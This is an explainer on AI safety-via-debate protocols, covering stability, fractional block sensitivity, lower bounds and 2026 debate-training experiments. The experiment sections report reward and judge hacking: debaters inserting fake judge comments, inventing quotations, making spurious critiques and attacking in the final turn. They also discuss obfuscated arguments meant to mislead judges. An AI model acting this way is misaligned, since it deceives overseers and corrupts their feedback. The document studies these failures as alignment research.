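A split of a claim into subclaims is stable if small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't much change the truth of the main claim. More exactly, suppose the correct answers to the subclaims are replaced with random ones, each wrong with probability at most *ε*. The split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and every way of choosing the random answers, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

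Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its girders are sound, and they are. If someone picks one girder at random and wrongly calls it cracked, each of the ten answers is wrong with probability 0.1, but the conclusion is always wrong. The smallest possible *ρ* is therefore 10. If one girder really is cracked, the bridge is unsafe, and the conclusion can be wrong only if the answer about that girder is wrong, so the smallest possible *ρ* is 1. Claims that rest on the weight of many studies usually fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues use the fact that the smallest possible *ρ* equals fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory.

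Because the rewards grow and an honest argument is stable, lying carries a large penalty for Bob. Suppose that *ρ* is 4, there are two splits, and Alice is defending a true claim. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0, which saves him the opening reward of 1/64. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, his new figures imply that the claim is certainly true. They differ from his earlier figure by 1, and since this difference has a weight of 1/16, he loses 1/16.

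He can avoid the contradiction only by being wrong about the subclaims. Because the argument is 4-stable, he must be wrong about at least one of them by 0.25 or more, and Alice picks that one. If he tells the truth in the next round, he loses 0.25 at a weight of 1/4, which is 1/16 again. If he keeps lying, he must be off by at least 0.0625 on a subclaim in the last split. When the human judges that subclaim, he loses 0.0625 at full weight, which is also 1/16. Wherever he stops lying, he loses at least four times what he saved.

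If the argument were unstable, Bob could gain by lying. Suppose Alice's claim is true, but in both splits it depends on ten subclaims that must all be true. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is false and give each the same chance, as he did with the intervals. This time he is lying, but after two splits his estimate is off by only 0.01. He loses 0.01 from the verdict but avoids an opening reward of about 0.016. After five splits, he would lose 0.00001 and avoid about 0.00024.

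The developer could set *ρ* to 10 to make the rewards grow fast enough to punish this lie as well. But the reward for honesty would be so small that, after five splits, training would need about 100,000 debates to detect it, as many as a critic choosing at random would need.

Soundness does not require stability. The proof constructs Bob's estimates in the same way however Alice splits a claim, so she can't defeat them by choosing subclaims that are unstable or that nobody can answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore wrote that the stability assumption is needed "for usefulness, but not for safety". If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol may fail to reward Alice for defending it, but it still will not reward her for a false answer.

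Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, because she can't get close to 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> unless she is nearly always right. This holds only if Bob is playing close to his best strategy, since a high reward might otherwise just mean that Bob is weak.

They also hope that most important questions fall into two groups. Some, such as mathematical claims, depend on every step being correct, and debaters could be required to prove those in Lean. Others rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence and might have stable arguments. Nobody has shown how many questions fall into either group, and an ordinary engineering argument may mix exact calculations with uncertain judgments in every branch.

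### What Alice has to know

The second condition, *A*-provability, requires Alice to have a single strategy that answers every subclaim correctly on nearly all questions.

Knowing that the main claim is true is therefore not enough. The physicist may know from thinking about energy that the streetcar keeps its speed, but be unable to judge every claim in a long version of the argument written for laypeople. That argument would not be provable, so the theorem would not guarantee the physicist a reward for honesty. This is one reason Barnes disputes how much of the original problem the protocol solves.

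In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said that honest arguments need to be compact as well as stable, and that the two requirements trade off against each other. A short argument may depend on every step, while a stable one may need too many subclaims to be practical. She thinks the important factor is how quickly evidence about who is being dishonest builds up as the debate moves through the tree.

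Irving added that provability is also needed, because stability alone would be easy to achieve. Debaters could turn a claim into polynomials, as Shamir did, and a single error would then affect the values at almost every point. There would always be plenty of evidence for or against the claim, but it would consist of questions that no model could answer.

### Right on average

The soundness guarantee holds on average over a given set of questions. As Li and colleagues point out, this is enough for training to reward honesty on all but a small share of questions, but it doesn't ensure that the debate will expose a false answer to any particular question. If 1% of the questions are about dangerous bridges, Alice could be wrong about all of them and still be right 99% of the time.

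The theorem about the result of training refers to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply to it. An honest Alice has one strategy that works against every Bob, but Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way. Li and colleagues think a strategy is much easier to reach in training if it is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. They later designed a protocol in which both debaters have a dominant strategy.

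Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates in which Bob's play is nearly the best reply to hers. If training comes close enough to the equilibrium, Alice will be right on more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions, which is more than 95% when *ε* = 1%.

This result requires arguments to be both stable and provable on almost every question. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction *ε*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> of the questions. With *ε* = 1%, *ρ* = 4 and five splits, that is about one question in 410,000. The limit is this strict because an honest Alice can lose about a point from a single failure, thousands of times what she normally gains on a question.

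The human's verdict is another weak point. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always judged claims with a negative tone to be improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate toward claims that people misjudge in this way. Bob could try to predict the mistaken verdicts, but they might contradict each other, and he would then lose for either disagreeing with the human or being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. Such systematic errors can make even the complete tree of human judgments give a wrong answer, before any protocol tries to shorten it.

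### The correction of July 2026

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. In that version, Bob gave a probability for each subclaim in turn, given particular answers to the earlier ones. It also defined stability using these conditional probabilities, and that definition caused the error. A revised version in July 2026, which added Chen, Li and Xun as authors, fixed the theorem. Bob now gives a joint distribution, and stability depends on the error in each subclaim's overall probability.

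The example of the ten intervals shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He gives each subclaim a 90% probability overall, which is off by 0.1. But if he takes the subclaims in order and assumes each time that all the earlier ones are true, his probability is 9/10 for the first, 8/9 for the second, 1/2 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth. That last probability is off by 1. If he had to keep every conditional probability within 0.1 of the truth, he would have to give all ten together at least a 35% chance of being true. Conjunctive arguments therefore looked more stable under the old definition than they do under the new one.

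The correction also affects the paper's claims about independent evidence. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that they had proved stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims at the bottom of the tree. Their construction followed John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It replaced each piece of evidence with several independent ones, took a majority vote, and repeated this at every level. With five copies at each of five levels, every original piece of evidence would require 3,125 independent ones.

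That proof used the old definition, and its construction doesn't achieve the same thing under the new one. For example, an argument might need ten subclaims to all be true, with each decided by a majority of three studies. Bob can pick one subclaim at random and say that two of its three studies are wrong. Each study then has only a 1/15 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always false. Voting has raised *ρ* from 10 to 15, making the argument less stable. Independence doesn't help, because the new definition lets Bob correlate his errors in any way.

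A weaker claim still holds. An argument is stable under the new definition if its conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and only errors in a large share of them would overturn it, whether or not the pieces are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that such arguments are common in empirical science and law, but they have not measured this.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes how pieces of evidence that share an undetected flaw can still mislead the judge. Suppose 11 studies each have a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about six in a million. But if all 11 rely on one assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, there is a 5% chance that they are all wrong. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the difference, because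 each has a 5% error rate in both cases. The new definition of stability doesn't protect against this, because it starts from correct answers to the subclaims, and a judge who shares the false assumption may accept all 11 studies.

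## Which arguments can any debate protocol check cheaply?

Prover-estimator debate guarantees a reward for honesty only if small errors can't overturn the argument. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved that no debate rules can remove this condition if they use human judgment only as a source of answers to questions. Under any such rules, an argument takes more work to check the more sensitive it is to errors. Li and colleagues also designed a simpler protocol that comes close to this limit.

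### Object or sample

The debaters first agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of the published papers support it". Alice says whether the main claim is true. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each one is true. She loses if her answers, combined under the agreed rule, don't imply what she said about the current claim.
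2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result is above a limit *ρ* that the developer set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim.

After *d* rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's, and otherwise Bob wins.

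Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He never has to decide whether a subclaim is true, so Alice gains nothing by choosing subclaims whose truth nobody can determine.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob is calculating the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's argument. Let *f* be the agreed rule and *z* the list of Alice's answers. A set *B* of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing all the answers in *B*, and no others, would change the conclusion. For example, if Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because only 49 supporting papers would remain.

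Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can give to sensitive blocks if the blocks containing any particular subclaim may have a combined weight of at most 1:

fbs<sub>*z*</sub>(*f*) = max Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

These weights describe the best way to hide an error. Suppose someone picks a block at random, in proportion to the weights, and falsifies every answer in it. The conclusion is then always wrong, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/fbs. When fbs is high, errors can overturn the conclusion even though any given answer is very unlikely to be wrong.

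This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In this case, the dual gives weights to subclaims instead of blocks:

fbs<sub>*z*</sub>(*f*) = min Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

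The dual describes the best way to look for an error. It gives each subclaim a weight, making the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that every set of mistakes that could overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. Bob draws each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

Both programs come from research on how much of its input an algorithm has to read. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson studied a checker who receives a claimed list of bits and compares it with the real list in a few random places. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits a 2013 paper by Avishay Tal with introducing the fractional measures.

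The dual has one constraint for each sensitive block, so it can be very large. Ten subclaims have 1,023 possible blocks, and 99 have about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Bob can still solve the dual easily if the rule treats all subclaims alike, as a majority vote does.

### From a clear majority to a chain of steps

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of those 66. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignore the others, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With a two-thirds majority among a large number of papers, one sixth of all the papers would have to change sides. That is a quarter of the papers Alice counts as supporting the claim, so the value is 4, the figure Li and colleagues use.

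If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of those 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the value is 50.

The last case is a chain of *q* steps that must all hold, like the bridge's ten girders. If Alice says they all hold, each step also needs a weight of 1, so the value is *q*.

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the claim requires both a majority of papers and a safety regulator's approval, and Alice says that 66 papers support it and the regulator has approved. The approval gets a weight of 1 and each supporting paper 1/17, for a total of about 4.9, so Bob checks the approval about 20% of the time. He has the same chance of finding a false answer if the approval is real but 17 papers are wrong. If he drew uniformly from all 100 subclaims, he would check the approval only 1% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* uses uniform spot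 checks, and this argument would count as very fragile under its robustness condition.

Random checks are likely to expose errors but can't rule them out. To be certain that 66 claimed supporters include a majority, a judge would have to confirm 50 of them, but ten random checks would expose a false majority about 95% of the time. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) constructed examples where the number of checks needed for certainty grows as the square of the fractional measure.

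### Why a false claim gets caught

To prove that Bob can catch a false claim, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her answers to the subclaims imply it. At least one of those answers must then be wrong too. If all her wrong answers were corrected, the agreed rule would give the right conclusion instead of hers. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, even if nobody knows which ones they are.

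The dual's constraints ensure that this block has weight at least 1. The total weight is at most *ρ*, since otherwise Alice would already have lost. So with probability at least 1/*ρ*, Bob draws a subclaim that Alice answered wrongly. The same reasoning applies to that subclaim in the next round. After *d* rounds, the debate ends with the human contradicting Alice with probability at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>.

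With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, each run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. Catching it therefore takes at most 64 runs on average, and about 191 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. Each run uses one human answer, whereas a tree that splits each claim into 99 subclaims at each of three levels has 970,299 leaves.

The number of runs needed rises steeply as the argument becomes more sensitive. The table gives an upper bound on the average number when Alice makes the same kind of claim at all three levels.

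| Alice's claim | Fractional block sensitivity | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 of 99 support it | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 of 99 support it | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 of 99 support it | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 of 99 support it | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps of a chain hold | 99 | 970,299 |

Exaggeration makes a false claim easier to catch. If Alice says that all 99 papers support a claim without majority support, more than half of her answers are wrong. With a limit of 4, she does best to claim only 66, the lowest number the limit allows. But if exactly 60 papers support a true claim, an honest Alice has to say 60, which the limit rules out, so she loses unless the developer raises the limit and does more runs. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify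 them.

For a strictly conjunctive argument, the protocol is no faster than exhaustive search. If a single leaf is false, each run has a 1 in 970,299 chance of ending there, so checking every leaf once would be at least as fast. Splitting the argument differently doesn't help. If Alice repeatedly halves a calculation of 1,024 steps, *ρ* is 2 at each of ten levels, and the product is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, the same as the number of steps.

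An argument that mixes both kinds of step falls in between. The published protocol uses one limit throughout, but the proof would work equally well with a separate limit at each level. Two levels of clear majorities and one level of 99 necessary steps would then take at most 4 × 4 × 99, or 1,584, runs on average. A bridge's safety case with one long checklist might still be practical to check, but one made entirely of checklists would take too many runs.

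### How the guarantees differ from prover-estimator debate

The two protocols handle the same class of stable arguments, but the new one gives stronger guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | The October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to produce | Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth | A solution to the dual program |
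| When false answers lose | On average over many questions | On every question, if the debate runs often enough |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategies |
| Unstable arguments | Alice can't count on a reward | Alice loses at once |

The new guarantee is worst-case, so it covers each dangerous bridge separately, no matter how small a share of the questions such bridges make up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written in their July 2026 paper that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. The new protocol, which Brown-Cohen helped design, showed that it was not.

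Under the new rules, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim wins whatever Bob does. Bob's sampling method also works against any strategy Alice uses, so he doesn't have to adapt to her as he does in prover-estimator debate. With enough runs, the method catches a false claim almost every time, though a Bob who knew where the flaw was could find it faster by going straight to it. Li and colleagues did not test experimentally whether the new rules make training easier.

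A single debate can be unreliable even with a worst-case guarantee. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, a dishonest Alice may still win 63 out of 64 debates. The developer has to either repeat the debate for each important answer or rely on training to respond to a small difference in win rates.

Repeating the debate causes a problem for an honest Alice who sometimes makes mistakes. The completeness theorem requires her to answer every subclaim correctly, just as prover-estimator debate requires provability. If she is right about the main claim but mispredicts the human's answer at 1% of the leaves, she has about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 191 runs. The developer could allow her a few losses, but in a five-round debate the guaranteed chance of catching a liar falls to 1 in 1,024 per run. An honest Alice with a 1% error rate would lose about ten times as often, so the developer could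 no longer rely on losses to distinguish her from a liar.

The protocol also requires Alice to give definite answers and assumes the human judge would too. If reviewers disagree about whether a paper has a serious flaw, the theorem doesn't specify how Alice should answer.

### Why other protocols can't do much better

The lower bound generalizes the result that 100 questions reveal little about a tree of 1,024 leaves. The checker has the same advantages, including unlimited conversation with Alice, and can ask the human-judgment oracle *m* questions. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ* at the correct answers. Li and colleagues proved that changing some of the leaves can then always change whether the main claim is true, while changing the checker's probability of accepting it by at most *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

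To be right at least 90% of the time both before and after this change, the checker must ask at least 0.8 × *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> questions. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 52. The new protocol needs about 147 runs, with one human answer each, to catch a false claim 90% of the time. For the same chance of success, the two numbers differ only by a constant factor at any tree depth. Li and colleagues call the protocol "instance optimal" because the bound applies to each particular tree, not just to the hardest tree of a given size.

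The proof uses the block weights from the original linear program. The probabilities that the checker asks about each leaf add up to at most *m*. If a block is picked at random in proportion to the weights, any given leaf is unlikely to be in it, so the probabilities for the leaves in the block have a small sum on average. Some block must have a sum no larger than that average. Falsifying that block changes the conclusion, but the checker will probably miss the errors, just as they would probably miss a single false leaf.

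In a tree, the errors can be spread thinly at every level. At the top, they affect a block of subclaims that gets at most a 1/*ρ* share of the checker's attention. Under each subclaim in that block, they affect another block that gets at most 1/*ρ* of the remaining attention, and so on. Gilmer and colleagues had already studied how the measure multiplies when one rule feeds into another. Li and colleagues note that this theory gives the same *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> when all the leaves are independent.

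Longer cross-examination would not reduce the number of questions, because the theorem already allows unlimited conversation with Alice. Aaronson reports a similar observation by Ran Raz and colleagues that, with a single prover, further rounds after the prover's first message don't reduce the number of places the checker has to look.

The bound counts questions from both the judge and Bob, the critic, so a protocol can use less human time than the bound suggests if Bob asks more of the questions, as in doubly-efficient debate. This tradeoff may be worthwhile where each prediction is accurate and takes little compute.

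The bound also applies only to checking a given tree, so another way of settling the question may avoid it. In the factoring example, the claim that none of ten intervals contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10, but a primality test settles the question without checking any interval. The bound does not restrict steps that a program can check, such as those in a Lean proof.

### What it would take to escape the bound

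A protocol can avoid the bound by using structure in human judgment. The theorem assumes that each leaf is a different question and that answering one gives no information about the others. If all 99 steps of a chain depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Ordinary arguments probably contain some repetition like this, but nobody has measured how much.

Other kinds of structure would help more, but they don't suit people. *How to Avoid Debate* showed that a single question could be enough if the oracle followed a low-degree polynomial. Aaronson proved that a quantum checker needs only about the square root of the number of questions, or roughly 8 instead of 64, but it must ask the oracle many questions in superposition, which nobody can do with a human judge.

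Another way is to exploit the limits on Alice's computation. In the lower bound, Alice can use any strategy, however hard it is to compute, but a real model can't find or plant every possible flaw. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might exploit this by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The test with planted prime factors was one such attempt, but its designers could not make it work in general.

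In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hoped for a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters understand it well enough to find the part containing any flaw. Such a protocol would need to credit Bob with knowledge he did not get by asking about leaves one at a time, and to show the judge that he has it.

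## Do trained language models use such arguments in debates?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models trained to win debates learn to use obfuscated arguments. In 2026, several research teams trained debaters or selected their most persuasive arguments, and found a lot of judge hacking. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of by being right. Readers can easily confuse it with obfuscation because a false answer can win in both cases.

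There is also some reason to expect obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a likely "attractor state" in some settings, meaning that debaters would tend to settle into it. Their evidence is that it emerged naturally in the human debates at OpenAI.

### What a test would need

The debaters would have to be capable and under real pressure to win. Simply asking a model to debate puts little pressure on it to find unusual ways of winning. Reinforcement learning creates that pressure by running many debates and making whatever led to a win more likely.

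To test whether trained models use obfuscated arguments in debates, researchers would need to know the right answers, so that they could tell when a false one had won. The arguments would also have to be long enough to split into subclaims, with a judge who sees only a few of the subclaims, because a capable critic can check every line of an argument that fits on a page.

The hardest part of testing this is measuring what the losing debater, here the critic, knew. Suppose its opponent defends a false answer with an argument tree of 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Researchers could ask the critic how likely the answer is to be wrong and which leaf is false. If the critic is 99% sure that the answer is wrong but names the false leaf only about once in 1,000 attempts, the argument is obfuscated. If the critic names the false leaf and still loses, the judge is at fault. If the critic believes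 the false answer, it has made the same mistake as its opponent.

To score the critic, the researchers must know where the flaw is even though neither debater does. They could withhold information from the debaters, such as the factors of a number they had multiplied together, or a program that checks every step. They would also have to compare debaters before and after training to see whether training had made such arguments more common.

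### Google DeepMind's training experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closest to meeting the requirement for training pressure. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as the judge and supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high rewards without doing the task well.

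Most earlier experiments did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2023 Michael and colleagues found debate effective when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. An earlier study led by Kenton had mixed results when the judge could see everything.

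The new experiment used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. It read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured her, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

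For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, once with rewards from the same judge and once with rewards based on the correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob as critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 percentage points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge and the correct answers, or about 45%. The improvement is small, and Kenton and colleagues cared more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell even as her rewards kept rising, whereas with a critic it stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer could not tell when to stop training on a task with no known answers.

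Without Bob, Alice learned crude tricks. She inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and 30% of the way through training she was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks worked because the judge had stopped being careful, whereas an obfuscated argument can mislead even a careful judge.

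### When the critic hacks the judge

With Bob added, a second debater could exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. The team therefore capped his critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could still reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in a way like this.

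Bob still argued dishonestly under the cap. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, used bold type and capitals, and insisted that her solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to let Bob lie because a developer would keep only Alice's opening solution after training. They worry more that the cap may stop him from explaining subtle flaws.

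This concern also applies to obfuscation. Alice's solution had no word limit, so she could benefit from any flaw that Bob would need more than 150 words to explain. Recursion would let Bob explain such a flaw over several short rounds, but these debates had no recursion. Bob's word limit protects the judge from his tricks, but it may also make complicated false arguments harder to refute.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy almost to its level in the ordinary debates. Her rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations.

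### Knowing the verdict and proving it

One result of the experiment partly resembles the honest debater's difficulty. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict.

A critic can therefore reach the right verdict and still have trouble getting the judge to accept it. But the experiment did not record whether Bob could find the mistake. He may have identified a wrong answer by solving the problem himself, or he may have found the exact error and still failed to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict or that its votes were too noisy.

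Their rules also made a flaw less decisive than it is in the theoretical halving game, where one wrong step settles the debate. The judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so a judge who accepted Bob's criticism might still have to solve the problem.

In another test, the team told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes even writing in her solution that she was supposed to be wrong. During training, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This is encouraging for problems that a model can solve, but an obfuscated argument would be most useful on problems that it can't. Alice also chose her own answers, whereas the dishonest debater in the physics debates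 had to defend a false one.

### A critic that always objects

Wells and colleagues carried out a similar experiment at about the same time. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, a set of competition math problems, with a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Training with a critic improved the solutions more than training without one. But Kenton and colleagues note that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

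The critic condemned every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. In debates with four turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept getting better. This can happen because a correct solution may still be more likely to win than a wrong one. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is four times as likely to win.

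These results come from one training run for each set of rules. The model could also solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments.

A spurious critique alleges a flaw that doesn't exist. Anyone who checked the solution could see this, so the critique isn't an obfuscated argument, but it closely resembles a dishonest debater's vague attack on a long, sound argument. If judges gave more weight to critics who say "I know this is wrong but can't find the flaw", they would help honest critics facing obfuscated arguments, but they would also reward the spurious critiques this critic had learned to make.

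### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Among the researchers covered here, only Guan and Hou trained models on a protocol designed to withstand obfuscation. Their prover and estimator were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The two models debated multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. Larger language models replaced the human judge.

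Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either, and training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what ordinary training can learn, and they argue that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the prover barely learned anything. It received at most 20 updates in the main run, one every five rounds, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

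The estimator's training also differed from the protocol. For each subclaim, it received a penalty of (*y* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. For example, the penalty for giving a false subclaim a 90% probability was 0.81. Under the protocol, the estimator instead loses whatever the prover gains.

Calibration training also requires someone to know whether each subclaim is true. Guan and Hou could get those answers from a larger model because the questions were about a passage it could read. Nobody can supply those answers for an obfuscated argument, so the experiment did not test the case the protocol was designed for.

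Guan and Hou acknowledge that their trees were shallow, that they built no set of arguments with hidden flaws, and that they did not measure obfuscation. Their work is evidence that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but not about whether it resists obfuscated arguments.

### Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it by sampling many arguments and choosing the ones the judge rated highest. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual reasoning and formal proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to more than 52,000 texts per problem, at a cost of about $500.

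Choosing the solutions that the judge found most convincing lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, and using the most persuasive critique instead made no measurable difference on average. A rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and visual reasoning but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think helped more than debate.

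Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The results may differ because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a debater than a long training run does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might become useful only when the solver is under more pressure.

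Sampling also finds only arguments that a model already writes fairly often. If one attempt in 1,000 were an obfuscated argument, a sample of 50 would include one only about 5% of the time. If such an argument won a few debates during training, reinforcement learning could gradually make it common.

The critics in these debates had no private reasoning, so they searched for mistakes in front of the judge. They often named several supposed flaws, realised these were not flaws, and only then found a real one, by which point the judge was suspicious of them. Private reasoning would solve this problem when the critic can find the flaw in a reasonable time, but with an obfuscated argument, the critic would search privately and still have no flaw to show the judge.

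### Critics that are free to agree

A critic's usefulness also depends on how much more it knows than the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. They did not train the debaters, and they let the critic agree with the proposed answer if it thought the answer was right.

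Debate did better than consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. In logic puzzles with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the judge's score rose from 0.77 to 0.91 on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a preprint by the same team, reports that in the combinations where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Debate did not help when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or when the judge summarised the critic's points instead of checking them.

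Part of debate's advantage over consultancy arose because consultancy badly misled some judges. With OpenAI's open-weight models on mathematics, for example, debate scored 0.75 and consultancy 0.68, but a judge who read only the proposed answer also scored 0.75.

Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. In one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

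A judge like this might reject an obfuscated argument without anyone finding its flaw, because the critic's overall verdict would be enough. But the verdict was informative here because nobody had trained the critic to win. In the discussion of the work, one researcher objected that this was not adversarial debate and sounded more like "a scaffolded grader". In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic, Bob, often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. If a critic objects whether or not the solution is correct, the judge learns little from the objection.

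### How human judges cope

Recent studies with human judges also concern persuasion and judges' errors, not obfuscation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies. The debates improved people's accuracy, but only to modestly above the 50% they would get by guessing. Consultancy did not help them. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more reliable, with about 75% correct, but they made up only 28% of the total.

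Reading the debates affected model judges very differently. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

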